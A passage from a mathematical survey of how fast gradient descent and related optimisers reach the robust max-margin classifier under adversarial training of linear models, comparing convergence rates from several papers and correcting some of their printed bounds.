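Charles and colleagues then prove a similar result for gradient descent on the logistic loss. The weights start at zero, the first step has size 1, and later steps have a constant size $\eta$ of at most

$$\left(\frac{2c}{\gamma_2 - c} + (1 + c)^2\right)^{-1}.$$

For $t \ge 2$, the worst-case loss then satisfies

$$L_c(w(t))\ \le\ \frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{\eta(t-1)}\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{(\log t)^2}{(\gamma_2 - c)^2}\right).$$

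General theory for convex functions with kinks guarantees only a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$. The faster rate is possible because the loss's only kink is at the origin and the weights stay away from it. For small steps on a smooth convex function, the loss at step $t$ exceeds the loss at any reference point by at most the squared distance to that point divided by about $2\eta t$. Charles and colleagues choose the reference point $\frac{\log t}{\gamma_2 - c}\,u_2$. Every worst-case score there is at least $\log t$, so the loss there is at most $1/t$. The squared length of this vector gives the $(\log t)^2$ factor in the bound.

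Every training point is robust once the average loss is at most $\log 2 / n$, because then no single example has a loss above $\log 2$, so no worst-case score is negative and every point has margin at least $c$. The number of steps needed to reach this loss grows like $n / (\eta(\gamma_2 - c)^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. The largest permitted step size shrinks in proportion to $\gamma_2 - c$ as $c$ approaches $\gamma_2$, so with that step size the number of steps grows like $1/(\gamma_2 - c)^3$.

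Such bounds cover the worst case and can be very loose. For the three-example data set with $c = 0.4$, the bound guarantees a margin of 0.4 after about 8,900 steps, but the first step reaches $(0.4, 0.1)$, which has a margin of 0.63.

For stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example per step, the loss at the average of the weights over time is of order $(\log t)^2 / (\eta t (\gamma_2 - c)^3)$ with high probability.

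For the exponential loss, Li and colleagues prove the rate $(\log t)^2 / (\eta t (\gamma_2 - c)^2)$ with $\ell_2$ perturbations. For $\ell_q$ perturbations with $1 < q < \infty$, they replace $\gamma_2 - c$ with the robust margin $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$, but the rate then also depends on the number of features through the very small step sizes they use.

### Tests on two discs and on irises

Charles and colleagues tested gradient descent on two small problems, with perturbation radii of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and a step size tuned for each radius. For the first, they drew 50 points from each of two discs of radius 1, centred at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and added the points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ so that $\gamma_2 = 1$. They started with weights $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the best direction, to see how each method corrects a bad classifier. For the second, they started from random weights and trained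 the classifier to separate two species in the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements, where $\gamma_2$ is about 1.22.

In both problems, adversarial training quickly reached a margin equal to its radius, and then the margin grew slowly. Clean training generally took much longer to reach the same margins. A larger radius usually meant a larger margin at any given step. Stochastic gradient descent gave almost the same results, with some noise in the margin on the Iris data. Both problems are easy and have few features, so they illustrate the bounds but don't test how the bounds scale.

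Adversarial training also reduced the clean loss faster than clean training did, although it does not minimise that loss. The identity $L_c(w) = e^{c\|w\|_2} L(w)$ for the exponential loss explains this. When the worst-case loss falls roughly like $1/t$, the smallest worst-case score is about $\log t$. Near the limit direction that score is $(\gamma_2 - c)\|w\|_2$, so the weights have length about $\log t / (\gamma_2 - c)$. Dividing the worst-case loss by $e^{c\|w\|_2}$ gives

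$$L(w(t))\ \approx\ t^{-\gamma_2/(\gamma_2 - c)},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Clean training gives $1/t$, a radius of half the threshold gives $1/t^2$, and a radius of $0.95\gamma_2$ gives $t^{-20}$.

Li and colleagues ran this last case for 25,000 steps on their four-example data set. The worst-case loss in adversarial training fell about as fast as the clean loss in clean training, while the clean loss in adversarial training fell far faster and the weights grew much longer. They call the speed-up exponential, though at a fixed radius it is only a larger power of $t$. They also prove a bound of order $\exp(-\mu\sqrt{T}/\log T)$, with $\mu$ a constant, when the radius depends on the planned number of steps $T$ and approaches $\gamma_2$ as $T$ grows. With the radius as printed, their lower bound on the length of the weights is negative, but the argument works if $(\gamma_2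 - c)^2$ is a large enough multiple of $(\log T)^2/T$, in place of their $\log T/T$. Choosing that radius requires knowing $\gamma_2$ to within roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$. Much of the faster fall in the loss also comes from the weights growing longer, which does not change any prediction.

### Perturbed examples without gradient descent

Charles and colleagues show that a learner may have to classify perturbed examples correctly for exponentially many rounds before it becomes robust. In each round, an adversary finds the worst $\ell_2$ perturbations for the current classifier and adds the perturbed points to the training set, which keeps all points from earlier rounds. The learner then picks any linear classifier that makes no mistakes on the whole set.

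Their data set has a positive example at distance $\gamma$ from the origin along the first axis and a negative example at its mirror image. Both signed examples are $(\gamma, 0, \dots, 0)$. For a small target margin $\varepsilon \le c$, the learner picks unit vectors of the form

$$w_t = \Big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\gamma},\ \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{\gamma^2}}\; v_t\Big),$$

where $v_t$ is a unit vector in the remaining $d - 1$ dimensions. Every such classifier has margin exactly $\varepsilon$. In response to an earlier classifier $w_i$, the adversary has added the signed example $\gamma e_1 - c\,w_i$, with $e_1$ the unit vector along the first axis. The new classifier gives it the score $\varepsilon - c\, w_t \cdot w_i$, which is positive as long as

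$$v_t \cdot v_i\ <\ \frac{\varepsilon(\gamma^2 - \varepsilon c)}{c(\gamma^2 - \varepsilon^2)}.$$

The learner can therefore continue for as long as it finds new directions $v_t$ that make a large enough angle with all the earlier ones. A set of points on a sphere with a minimum angle between any two is called a spherical code. Mutually perpendicular vectors would give only $d - 1$ rounds, but if the angles may be slightly smaller than 90 degrees, the largest code grows exponentially with the dimension. The resulting number of rounds is at least

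$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{K(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{(\gamma + \varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

for some constant $K > 0$.

With $\gamma = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the vectors need to be about 79 degrees apart. A standard argument with random vectors shows that at least 10,000 such vectors exist in 1,000 dimensions, and about $10^{40}$ in 10,000. For as many rounds as there are vectors, the learner can classify every point correctly, including all the adversary's earlier examples, and still have a margin only a fifth of the adversary's radius.

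This learner chooses the worst classifier available, whereas a support vector machine would find the best direction in the first round, before training on any perturbed examples. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that relies only on perturbed data and zero training error. The guarantee for gradient descent must also use how its steps change the weights.

### How slow clean gradient descent is

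To show that gradient descent alone is also not enough, Charles and colleagues use one positive example at $(1, 0)$, the logistic loss, a step size of 1 and the starting point $(0, b)$ with $b > 0$. The second weight never changes, because the second feature is zero. The first weight $a_t$ follows

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \frac{1}{1 + e^{a_t}}, \qquad a_0 = 0,$$

and never exceeds $\log(t + 1)$. The margin is $a_t/\sqrt{a_t^2 + b^2}$, so a margin of $m$ requires $a_t \ge bm/\sqrt{1 - m^2}$, and therefore

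$$t + 1\ \ge\ \exp\left(\frac{bm}{\sqrt{1 - m^2}}\right).$$

The paper prints the larger exponent $b/(1 - m)$. Its last step assumes that $m/\sqrt{1 - m^2}$ is at least $1/(1 - m)$, which is false for every $m$ between 0 and 1. The difference is large even for $b = 1$:

| Target margin $m$ | First weight needed | Steps gradient descent takes | Minimum steps in the printed theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
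| 0.5 | 0.58 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 9 | 22,027 |
| 0.99 | 7.02 | about 1,120 | about $10^{43}$ |

For margins close to 1, the correct exponent is about $b/\sqrt{2(1 - m)}$. The number of steps still grows faster than any power of $1/(1 - m)$ and exponentially with $b$.

The comparison with adversarial training is also flawed because the two theorems assume different starting points. The polynomial bound for adversarial training assumes that training starts from zero, and from there clean gradient descent would reach the maximum margin on this data set in a single step.

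Starting both methods from $(0, b)$ gives a fairer comparison, and adversarial training is still much faster. While the margin is below $c$, the worst-case score is negative, so the logistic loss gives the example a weight of more than $1/2$. Each step then raises the first weight by at least $(1 - c^2)/2$, while the perturbation shrinks the second weight (provided $b \ge c/2$). The margin therefore reaches $c$ within about $2cb/(1 - c^2)^{3/2}$ steps, a bound that is linear in $b$. For $b = 10$ and $c = 0.9$ the bound is about 220 steps, but running the recursion by hand shows that 13 are enough. Clean training needs about 930 million steps to reach the same margin.

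Clean training can also be exponentially slow when the weights start at zero. In the three-example data set, the second weight approaches 0.58 and the first grows like $\log t / 0.8$, so the margin falls short of 0.8 by about $0.28/\log t$. Reaching a margin of 0.79 takes more than $10^{12}$ steps, and reaching 0.795 takes more than $10^{24}$. For adversarial training with $c$ equal to the target margin, the bound of Charles and colleagues guarantees these margins after about 3.4 billion and 33 billion steps, respectively. Halving the shortfall therefore squares the number of steps for clean training but multiplies the bound for adversarial training by only about ten. Their general conclusion still holds, although their theorem for clean training does not.

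The margin can also grow slowly in nonlinear networks. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, in a class of these networks, clean gradient descent almost always approaches the optimal robust margin at a rate of only $1/\log t$.

### Large steps in clean training

Much larger steps can bring the clean loss down faster than the $1/t$ rate of small constant ones. Feng and Paudice cite a result of Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and Yu (2024) that the loss in clean logistic regression may rise and fall at first but eventually only falls. With a step size proportional to the number of steps $T$, the final loss is about $1/T^2$. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that a constant step size of $1/\varepsilon$ brings the loss down to $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps that is only a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.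 The power depends on the margin and the rank of the data.

If $\gamma_2$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the examples have length at most 1, a single large step is enough. All signed examples then lie within 45 degrees of $u_2$, so no two are more than 90 degrees apart, and their average classifies all of them correctly. The first step moves in the direction of that average, and a large step size makes every score large.

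Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* that gradient descent with step sizes that adapt to the current loss needs at most $1/\gamma_2^2$ steps to make the loss as small as desired. This equals the bound for the clean perceptron. They also construct data sets on which every first-order method needs on the order of $1/\gamma_2^2$ steps to find a separator.

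These results concern the loss, which can fall without the boundary moving, so they say little about robustness.

### No uniform rate under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations

Large steps do not bring the same benefit to adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. On any fixed data set with $c < \gamma_\infty$, the worst-case loss still goes to zero for every constant step size, and Feng and Paudice show that it falls like $1/t$ up to logarithmic factors. But the constants depend on the data, and their Theorem 4.2 shows that no bound can hold for all data sets at once. For every radius $c$ between 0 and 2 and every $T > 64/c$, there is a data set with one example on which gradient descent from zero has

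$$L_c(w(T))\ \ge\ \log\Big(1 + \frac{c}{192}\Big)$$

whatever constant step size it uses.

The example belongs to the same family as the one with 10,000 tiny features. It has one feature equal to 2 and $q^2$ features equal to $1/q$, where $q = 4T^2$, for a total of $16T^4 + 1$ features. As before, the robust max-margin direction uses only the large feature. For every $T$, the example's Euclidean length is $\sqrt{5}$ and the robust margin is $2 - c$.

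The trouble comes from the tiny features' weights, which jump back and forth across zero. A smaller version with $q = 100$, $c = 1$ and a step size of 1 shows how:

| Step | Weight on the large feature | Each tiny feature's weight | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 | −48.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.985 | −9,946.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.025 | −244.5 |

The first step uses the clean example and gives each tiny feature a small positive weight. The adversary then lowers each of these features from 0.01 to −0.99, and the second step makes their weights strongly negative. The adversary responds by raising the features to 1.01, and the third step makes the weights positive again. Each weight does little harm alone, but together the 10,000 weights do more harm than the steady progress on the large feature can offset.

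The proof for general $q$ treats large and small steps separately. With large steps, the large feature adds at most $4\eta T$ to the worst-case score by step $T$, while the tiny features subtract at least $\eta c T^2/2$. Since $T > 64/c$, the total is negative, so the adversary can still make the classifier misclassify its only training point. With steps below a constant multiple of $\log T/(cT^2)$, the weight on the large feature grows little by step $T$, and the score stays below $\log(192/c)$. This second case gives the lower bound on the loss, which at $c = 1$ is only about 0.005, compared with an initial loss of 0.69. A loss of 0.005 would be compatible with a robust training point.

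The loss on this data set also rises infinitely often, even after it has become small. Suppose the tiny weights go from positive to negative and back to positive in two steps. The adversary's contributions to the two updates nearly cancel, but the features' contributions are positive both times, so the weights end slightly higher than they began. For each unit of positive weight, a tiny feature adds $1/q$ to the clean score and the adversary subtracts $c$, so higher weights lower the worst-case score. Across all $q^2$ tiny features, this decrease exceeds the increase from the large feature over the two steps, so at least one of the steps must have raised the worst-case loss. Feng and Paudice prove that such pairs of steps occur infinitely often. In clean training, by contrast, the loss only falls after some point.

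This is consistent with convergence on a fixed data set, because the theorem uses a different data set for each $T$. If we train on one of these data sets for more than $T$ steps, the tiny weights stay bounded while the weight on the large feature grows without limit, so the loss goes to zero. While the worst-case score is negative, the large feature adds at least $\eta(2-c)^2/2$ to it at each step, and the tiny weights never subtract much more than $\eta c^2q^2$ in total. The score therefore turns positive within about $2c^2q^2/(2-c)^2$ steps. For $c = 1$ this is about twice the number of features, or 20,000 steps in the small version.

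The dimension matters because an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that moves every feature by $c$ has Euclidean length $c\sqrt{d}$. An $\ell_2$ perturbation has length at most $c$ in any dimension, so the bounds of Charles and colleagues do not include $d$. However, the data sets that Feng and Paudice construct are extremely high-dimensional. Their theorem requires $T > 32$, so even the smallest data set has nearly 19 million features, and ruling out a fast fall in the loss over 1,000 steps requires 16 trillion features.

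## How fast the direction converges

Gradient descent can make every training point robust within a few steps, but the weights usually take far longer to turn to the robust max-margin direction. The known rates after $T$ steps range from $1/\log T$ to $1/T^2$, depending on the assumptions. With a fixed perturbation radius and a constant step size, the guarantees are only logarithmic. A rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ requires a radius chosen to suit $T$, and the fastest rates require step sizes that grow as the loss falls.

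### Directional error and margin shortfall

The rates also bound different quantities. Some bound the directional error, which is the distance between $w(t)/\|w(t)\|_2$ and the robust max-margin direction $u$. This distance is close to the angle $\theta$ between $w(t)$ and $u$ when $\theta$ is small. Others bound the margin shortfall, which is the robust margin $\gamma$ minus the smallest worst-case score of $w(t)/\|w(t)\|_2$.

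A small shortfall implies a small directional error. Among all weighted averages of the perturbed signed examples, the one closest to the origin is $\gamma u$. A unit weight vector at angle $\theta$ to $u$ gives this point the score $\gamma\cos\theta$, and its smallest worst-case score cannot be higher. Hence

$$\text{shortfall}\ \ge\ \gamma(1 - \cos\theta) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,(\text{directional error})^2.$$

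A shortfall of $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees a directional error of at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\gamma}$. This square root is unavoidable in general. For the examples at $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$ with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $1/4$, the error equals the bound whenever both weights are positive. On other data, the shortfall is much larger for the same directional error. With two copies of $(0.8, 0.6)$ and one of $(0.8, -0.6)$, tilting the weights by a small angle $\theta$ towards the second axis produces a shortfall of about $0.6\,\theta$.

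### A fixed radius

With $\ell_2$ perturbations, the orthogonal part $r$ of the weights typically stays bounded, so the directional error depends on how fast the part $v$ along $u_2$ grows. Let $g = \gamma_2 - c$. Near the limit direction, the smallest worst-case score is about $gv$, and each step raises $v$ by about $\eta g e^{-gv}$, ignoring constant factors. For small steps this gives

$$v(t) \approx \frac{1}{g}\log(1 + \eta g^2 t).$$

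At a fixed radius, $v$ therefore grows like $(\log t)/g$, and the error is about $\|r\|_2\,(\gamma_2 - c)/\log t$. Clean training is the case $c = 0$. A positive radius reduces the error by a constant factor in the long run, but convergence stays logarithmic. For clean training with the exponential loss and constant steps, *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* proves that the error is of order $\log n/\log t$ and that this rate is tight in both $n$ and $t$.

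For $\ell_q$ perturbations with $1 < q < \infty$, the guarantee of Li and colleagues is weaker. Their margin argument shows that $1 - \cos\theta$ is of order $\log n/\log t$, so the directional error is only known to fall like $1/\sqrt{\log t}$. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and any constant step size, Feng and Paudice improve this to

$$\frac{\log\log t}{\log t}.$$

They also prove that no faster rate can hold for all data sets and radii. Their example is the two-point data set above with $c = 1/4$, where the first weight grows like $4\log t$ and the second like $4\log\log t$, so the error divided by $\log\log t/\log t$ tends to exactly 1. The second weight lags because only one of the two shifted examples raises it. Once the scores are large, it grows by about

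$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{w_2/4}}$$

for each unit of growth in the first, so $e^{w_2/4}$ grows in proportion to $w_1$.

The formula $\log\log t/\log t$ gives an error of 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after $10^{12}$. Solving the update equations more closely for a step size of 1 gives about 0.20 and 0.13. After $10^{12}$ steps, the $\ell_\infty$ margin is still about 0.47, compared with a limit of 0.5. The robust margin converges much sooner and is within about 2% of its limit after a million steps, because its shortfall depends on the square of the angle.

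On these two examples, the $\log\log t$ factor appears only at $c = 1/4$, where the perturbation cancels the second coordinate of the first example. At $c = 1/8$, $r$ stays bounded and the error falls like $1/\log t$. At $c = 3/8$, the shifted examples are $(1/8, -1/8)$ and $(1/8, 1/8)$, which push the second weight in opposite directions and balance when it is zero. With a step size of 1, the second weight shrinks roughly like $1/t$ while the first grows like $\log t$, so the error falls like $1/(t\log t)$. A fixed radius can therefore give faster convergence on particular data than the general guarantee, which is logarithmic.

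### A radius tuned to the length of the run

The formula for $v(t)$ also shows which $\ell_2$ radius makes the weights longest after a given number of steps $T$. If $g = \gamma_2 - c$ is large, the loss falls early and the steps become tiny. If $g$ is very small, the steps stay the same size but each adds only about $\eta g$ to $v$. The best compromise is

$$\gamma_2 - c \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{\eta T}}, \qquad v(T) \approx 0.8\sqrt{\eta T}.$$

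The bound on $r$ from Li and colleagues does not depend on the radius, so the directional error is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. At this radius, the worst-case loss is still about a fifth of its initial value when the run ends, so the steps never become negligible.

Li and colleagues derive the rate from a lower bound on the length of the weights,

$$\|w(T)\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma_2 - c}\,\log\left(\frac{\eta T(\gamma_2 - c)^2}{n^{1 + 1/\alpha}(\log T)^2}\right),$$

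where $\alpha$ measures how well the support vectors surround $u_2$. If the fraction inside the logarithm equals $e$, the length is at least $1/(\gamma_2 - c)$. This requires

$$(\gamma_2 - c)^2 = \frac{e\,n^{1+1/\alpha}(\log T)^2}{\eta T},$$

and the directional error is then of order $\log T/\sqrt{\eta T}$ for fixed $n$ and $\alpha$. This is the correction to their printed radius mentioned earlier. (Their proof omits only the factor $e$, which makes the lower bound zero.)

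The proof also supports a stronger bound than the one in the theorem. The theorem bounds $1 - \cos\theta$ by a multiple of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, which by itself guarantees only that the directional error shrinks at a rate of about $T^{-1/4}$. The slow term comes from the inner product of $r$ with $u_2$, but this is zero by definition, so $1 - \cos\theta$ is of order $(\log T)^2/T$. Li and colleagues need this stronger bound when they compare step counts. They state that adversarial training needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to reach a directional error of $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, while clean training needs a number exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

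In their test on the four-example data set, with $c = 0.95\gamma_2$, the direction also converged much faster in adversarial training than in clean training, even though they used a step size of 0.1 for adversarial training and 1 for clean training. The size of the effect follows from the update equations, which after 25,000 steps give weights of length about 10 for clean training and 35 for adversarial training, with directional errors of about 0.11 and 0.03 respectively.

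The test used a single radius, so it does not show how the error scales with $T$. But the radius was nearly ideal for a run of this length, since $2/\sqrt{\eta T}$ is 0.04 and $\gamma_2 - c$ was 0.05. With a radius tuned for $T$ steps, training for 100 times as many steps increases the norm of the weights less than fourfold, whereas choosing a new radius for the longer run would increase it tenfold. No single radius gives an error that keeps falling like $1/\sqrt{t}$.

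The abstract of the 2019 preprint by Li and colleagues gives the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate but omits the dependence of the perturbation radius on $T$. The published version's abstract refers to a fixed $T$ and a properly chosen perturbation size.

This choice of radius requires a precise estimate of $\gamma_2$ in advance, because above $\gamma_2$ the worst-case loss has a finite minimiser, which generally points in a different direction from $u_2$. In the four-example data set, every signed example has a component of 1 along $u_2$, so $\gamma_2 = 1$ and the first-order condition along $u_2$ is $c\cos\theta = 1$. Setting $c = 1.01$ instead of 0.95 therefore trains a classifier that points 8 degrees away from $u_2$. Its directional error is 0.14, which is larger than that of clean training after 25,000 steps, and more training does not reduce it.

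### Step sizes that grow as the loss falls

A tuned radius works by keeping the loss, and hence the steps, from shrinking too early. Normalised gradient descent does this directly by dividing the step size by the current loss:

$$w(t+1) = w(t) - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_c(w(t))}{L_c(w(t))},$$

where $\alpha$ is now a constant. For the exponential loss, the step is $\alpha$ times a weighted average of the shifted examples, with weights that sum to one. By the acute-angle lemma, each step adds at least $\alpha\gamma$ to $v$. The weights then grow in proportion to $t$ instead of $\log t$, at any radius below $\gamma_q$.

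On the data set with two copies of $(0.8, 0.6)$ and one of $(0.8, -0.6)$, clean training with a constant step size takes more than $10^{12}$ steps to reach an $\ell_2$ margin of 0.79. With normalised steps and $\alpha = 1/2$, the first weight grows by 0.4 per step while the second settles at about 0.58, so the margin reaches 0.79 after about 90 steps and 0.795 after about 175. By the 90th step, the loss is so small that the step size $\alpha/L$ is about $10^{12}$.

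With normalised steps, $\ell_2$ perturbations slow training. At $c = 0.4$, the first weight grows by about 0.2 per step, because the perturbation cancels half of each example's component along $u_2$. Adversarial training then needs about twice as many steps as clean training to reach the same $\ell_2$ margin. The speed-up from a tuned radius is thus a step-size effect. In their preprint, Li and colleagues note that Nacson and colleagues had obtained a similar rate with normalised gradient descent on clean data.

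Proving that normalised steps attain the full margin takes more care. The usual proof bounds how much each step lowers the loss, but its error terms add up to too much when $\alpha$ is constant. Nacson and colleagues made $\alpha$ shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, which gives a margin shortfall of order $(\log n + \log T)/\sqrt{T}$. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* keeps $\alpha$ constant and tracks the relative weights of the examples in the gradient. These weights follow mirror descent updates on a smooth dual problem whose solution gives the largest margin, and analysing them improves the clean rate to $\log n/T$. The paper notes that such aggressive steps are rare in practice and that it is unclear whether they carry over to deep learning.

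### Adversarial training as a game

The worst perturbations change with the weights, so adversarial training needs a further argument. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, treat training as a repeated game. One player chooses a weight vector $w$, another chooses example weights $\pi_i$ that sum to one, and $n$ more players each choose the perturbation $\delta_i$ of one example. The first player tries to maximise

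$$\sum_i \pi_i\, w \cdot z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\, w \cdot \delta_i - \frac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

and the others try to minimise it. The perturbations enter with equal weights $1/n$ instead of $\pi_i$, which makes no difference to the minimum because the worst perturbation lowers every score by the same $c\|w\|_p$. Against the worst choices of the other players, a vector $w$ therefore earns

$$m(w) = s(w) - \frac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

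where $s(w)$ is its smallest worst-case score. The maximum of $m$ is at $w = \gamma u$, so a solution of the game points in the robust max-margin direction.

With the right rule for each player, the game reproduces normalised gradient descent:

- The first player chooses the $w$ that would have been best against the other players' last choices. This is the weighted average of the shifted examples, or $-\nabla L_c/L_c$. Adding up these choices, each multiplied by $\alpha$, gives the weights of the classifier.
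- The second player sets $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{-w(t)\cdot z_i}$, where $w(t)$ is the classifier. These are the relative weights of the examples in the gradient of the exponential loss.
- The remaining players choose the worst perturbations for the classifier.

The rate then follows from the players' regrets. A player's regret is the gap between its total result over all rounds and the result of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Let $C_T$ be the sum of the regrets, averaged over the rounds and over the $n$ perturbation players, and let $\bar{w}$ be the first player's average choice, which has the same direction as the classifier. A standard result for such games is that $m(\bar{w})$ is within $C_T$ of $m(w)$ for every $w$. Comparing $\bar{w}$ with the vector of the same length along $u$ gives

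$$s(\bar{w}) - \frac{1}{2}\|\bar{w}\|_2^2\ \ge\ \gamma\|\bar{w}\|_2 - \frac{1}{2}\|\bar{w}\|_2^2 - C_T.$$

The quadratic terms cancel, so the margin shortfall is at most $C_T/\|\bar{w}\|_2$. The quadratic term in $m$ also bounds $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\bar{w} - \gamma u\|_2^2$ by $C_T$. This second bound keeps $\bar{w}$ away from zero once $C_T$ is small, and the directional error is then at most of order $\sqrt{C_T}$.

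$C_T$ is about $\log n/T$, which shrinks faster than the order $1/\sqrt{T}$ given by general bounds for online learning, because the two players' regrets partly cancel. The first player responds to the previous round, so its regret grows when the example weights change, but the same changes reduce the second player's regret by at least as much. The total regret is therefore about $\log n$, and dividing by the $T$ rounds gives the rate.

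Changes in the perturbations allow no such reduction. Wang and colleagues bound them using the curvature of the $\ell_q$ ball for $1 < q \le 2$. On a curved ball, the worst perturbation moves in proportion to the change in the weights' direction. With normalised steps, the length of the weights is proportional to $t$, so each step changes their direction by about $1/t$. The squares of these changes have a finite sum, so the shortfall remains of order $\log n/T$ for fixed $q$, dimension and margin. The bound does not depend on the dimension when $q = 2$. As $q$ approaches 1, its dependence on the dimension becomes linear and another factor grows without limit.

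The proof does not cover $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, because the worst perturbation jumps from one corner of the $\ell_\infty$ box to another whenever a weight changes sign, however long $w$ is. Normalised steps can still converge in direction for $\ell_\infty$. For example, if both signed examples are $(2, 1)$ and $c = 1.5$, the first weight grows by $0.5\alpha$ per step, while the second keeps crossing zero but stays below $2.5\alpha$ in size. The directional error is then at most about $5/t$.

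The result also requires $c$ to be at most half the $\ell_q$ margin of the clean max-margin direction $u_2$. If $u_2$ has a much smaller $\ell_q$ margin than the best classifier, this condition rules out most radii below $\gamma_q$, including those large enough to bring the classifier close to the largest $\ell_q$ margin.

### Acceleration and the comparison with clean training

Wang and colleagues obtain a faster rate by adding Nesterov's acceleration, which computes each gradient at a point extrapolated from earlier steps. The step size is $t/2$ divided by the loss, so it grows even faster. In the game, round $t$ has weight $t/2$, and the players that choose example weights and perturbations use the last round as a prediction of the next. For $1 < q \le 2$, the total regret again stays bounded while the round weights sum to about $T^2/4$, so the margin shortfall falls like $\log n/T^2$.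 For $2 < q < \infty$, where the ball is too flat in places, they prove a rate of $\log n/T$ with a term that depends on the dimension. Both results require $c$ to be at most a third of the $\ell_q$ margin of $u_2$.

These rates match the fastest that Wang and colleagues cite for clean training, which are $\log n/T$ for gradient descent with aggressive steps and $\log n/T^2$ with momentum or Nesterov's acceleration. Earlier guarantees had left open whether adversarial training was inherently slower. For linear classifiers with these perturbation norms, adversarial training has the same rate in $T$ as clean training, although the constants also depend on the radius and, for $q \ne 2$, on the dimension.

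The game analysis bounds the directional error only by the square root of the margin rate. Normalised steps therefore guarantee an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, about the same as tuning the $\ell_2$ radius gives, but without needing to know $\gamma_2$ to within $1/\sqrt{T}$. Acceleration improves the guarantee to order $1/T$.

The table lists the rates and omits constants that depend on the data, the radius and the dimension. A step size is "small" if it makes the loss decrease at every step.

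| Method | Perturbation norm | Step size | Rate | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, clean (*Characterizing the implicit bias*) | none | constant, small | $\log n/\log T$ | directional error |
| Gradient descent, fixed radius (Li and colleagues) | $\ell_q$, $1 < q < \infty$ | constant, small | $\log n/\log T$ | $1 - \cos\theta$ |
| Gradient descent, fixed radius (Feng and Paudice) | $\ell_\infty$ | any constant | $\log\log T/\log T$ | directional error |
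| Gradient descent, radius tuned to $T$ (from the lemmas of Li and colleagues) | $\ell_2$ | constant, small | $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ | directional error |
| Normalised gradient descent (Wang and colleagues) | $\ell_q$, $1 < q \le 2$ | proportional to 1/loss | $\log n/T$ | margin shortfall |
| Accelerated method (Wang and colleagues) | $\ell_q$, $1 < q \le 2$ | proportional to $t$/loss | $\log n/T^2$ | margin shortfall |
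| Accelerated method (Wang and colleagues) | $\ell_q$, $2 < q < \infty$ | proportional to $t$/loss | $\log n/T$ | margin shortfall |
| Normalised gradient descent, clean (*Characterizing the implicit bias*) | none | proportional to 1/loss | $\log n/T$ | margin shortfall |
| Accelerated methods, clean (cited by Wang and colleagues) | none | growing as the loss falls | $\log n/T^2$ | margin shortfall |

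## How the optimiser and the parameterisation change the selected margin

The robust max-margin direction depends on the Euclidean norm because gradient descent measures its steps in that norm. An optimiser that measures its steps in another norm selects a different classifier on the same worst-case loss. Gradient descent can also select a different classifier if we write the weights as products of other parameters, because a short step in those parameters is not always a short step in the weights.

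### Steepest descent on the worst-case loss

Besides gradient descent ($r = 2$) and coordinate descent ($r = 1$), steepest descent in the norm $\ell_r$ includes sign descent ($r = \infty$), which changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each partial derivative. For perturbations of $\ell_q$ size at most $c$, the robust margin now has two norms to choose,

$$\gamma_{r,q}(c) = \max_{\|w\|_r = 1} \Big( \min_i\, w \cdot z_i - c\|w\|_p \Big),$$

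where the $z_i$ are the signed examples and $p$ is the dual exponent of $q$.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that steepest descent with vanishing steps attains this margin. Their Theorem 4.3 covers the exponential loss, any starting point, any $r \ge 1$ and any perturbation norm. On robustly separable data,

$$\min_i \frac{w(t) \cdot z_i - c\|w(t)\|_p}{\|w(t)\|_r}\ \longrightarrow\ \gamma_{r,q}(c).$$

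Equivalently, the optimiser selects the classifier with the smallest $\ell_r$ norm among those that give every perturbed training point a score of at least 1. With $r = 2$, this is the robust support vector machine that Li and colleagues found for gradient descent.

The formula separates the effect of the optimiser from that of the adversary. Let $r^*$ be the dual exponent of $r$, and let $m_{r^*}(w)$ and $m_q(w)$ be the margins of $w$ in the norms $\ell_{r^*}$ and $\ell_q$. For a vector with $\|w\|_r = 1$ that separates the data, the smallest worst-case score is

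$$m_{r^*}(w)\left(1 - \frac{c}{m_q(w)}\right).$$

The optimiser determines the first factor and the perturbations determine the second. As with gradient descent, a larger radius can only raise the $\ell_q$ margin of the selected classifier and lower its $\ell_{r^*}$ margin. The limit again minimises a mixed norm, here $\|w\|_r + \mu\|w\|_p$ with $\mu = c/\gamma_{r,q}(c)$, among classifiers whose clean scores are all at least 1.

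For $1 < r < \infty$, only one direction attains the robust margin, so the weights converge in direction to it. For coordinate and sign descent, several directions can attain it, and then the theorem guarantees only that the margin converges.

### The proof and its limits

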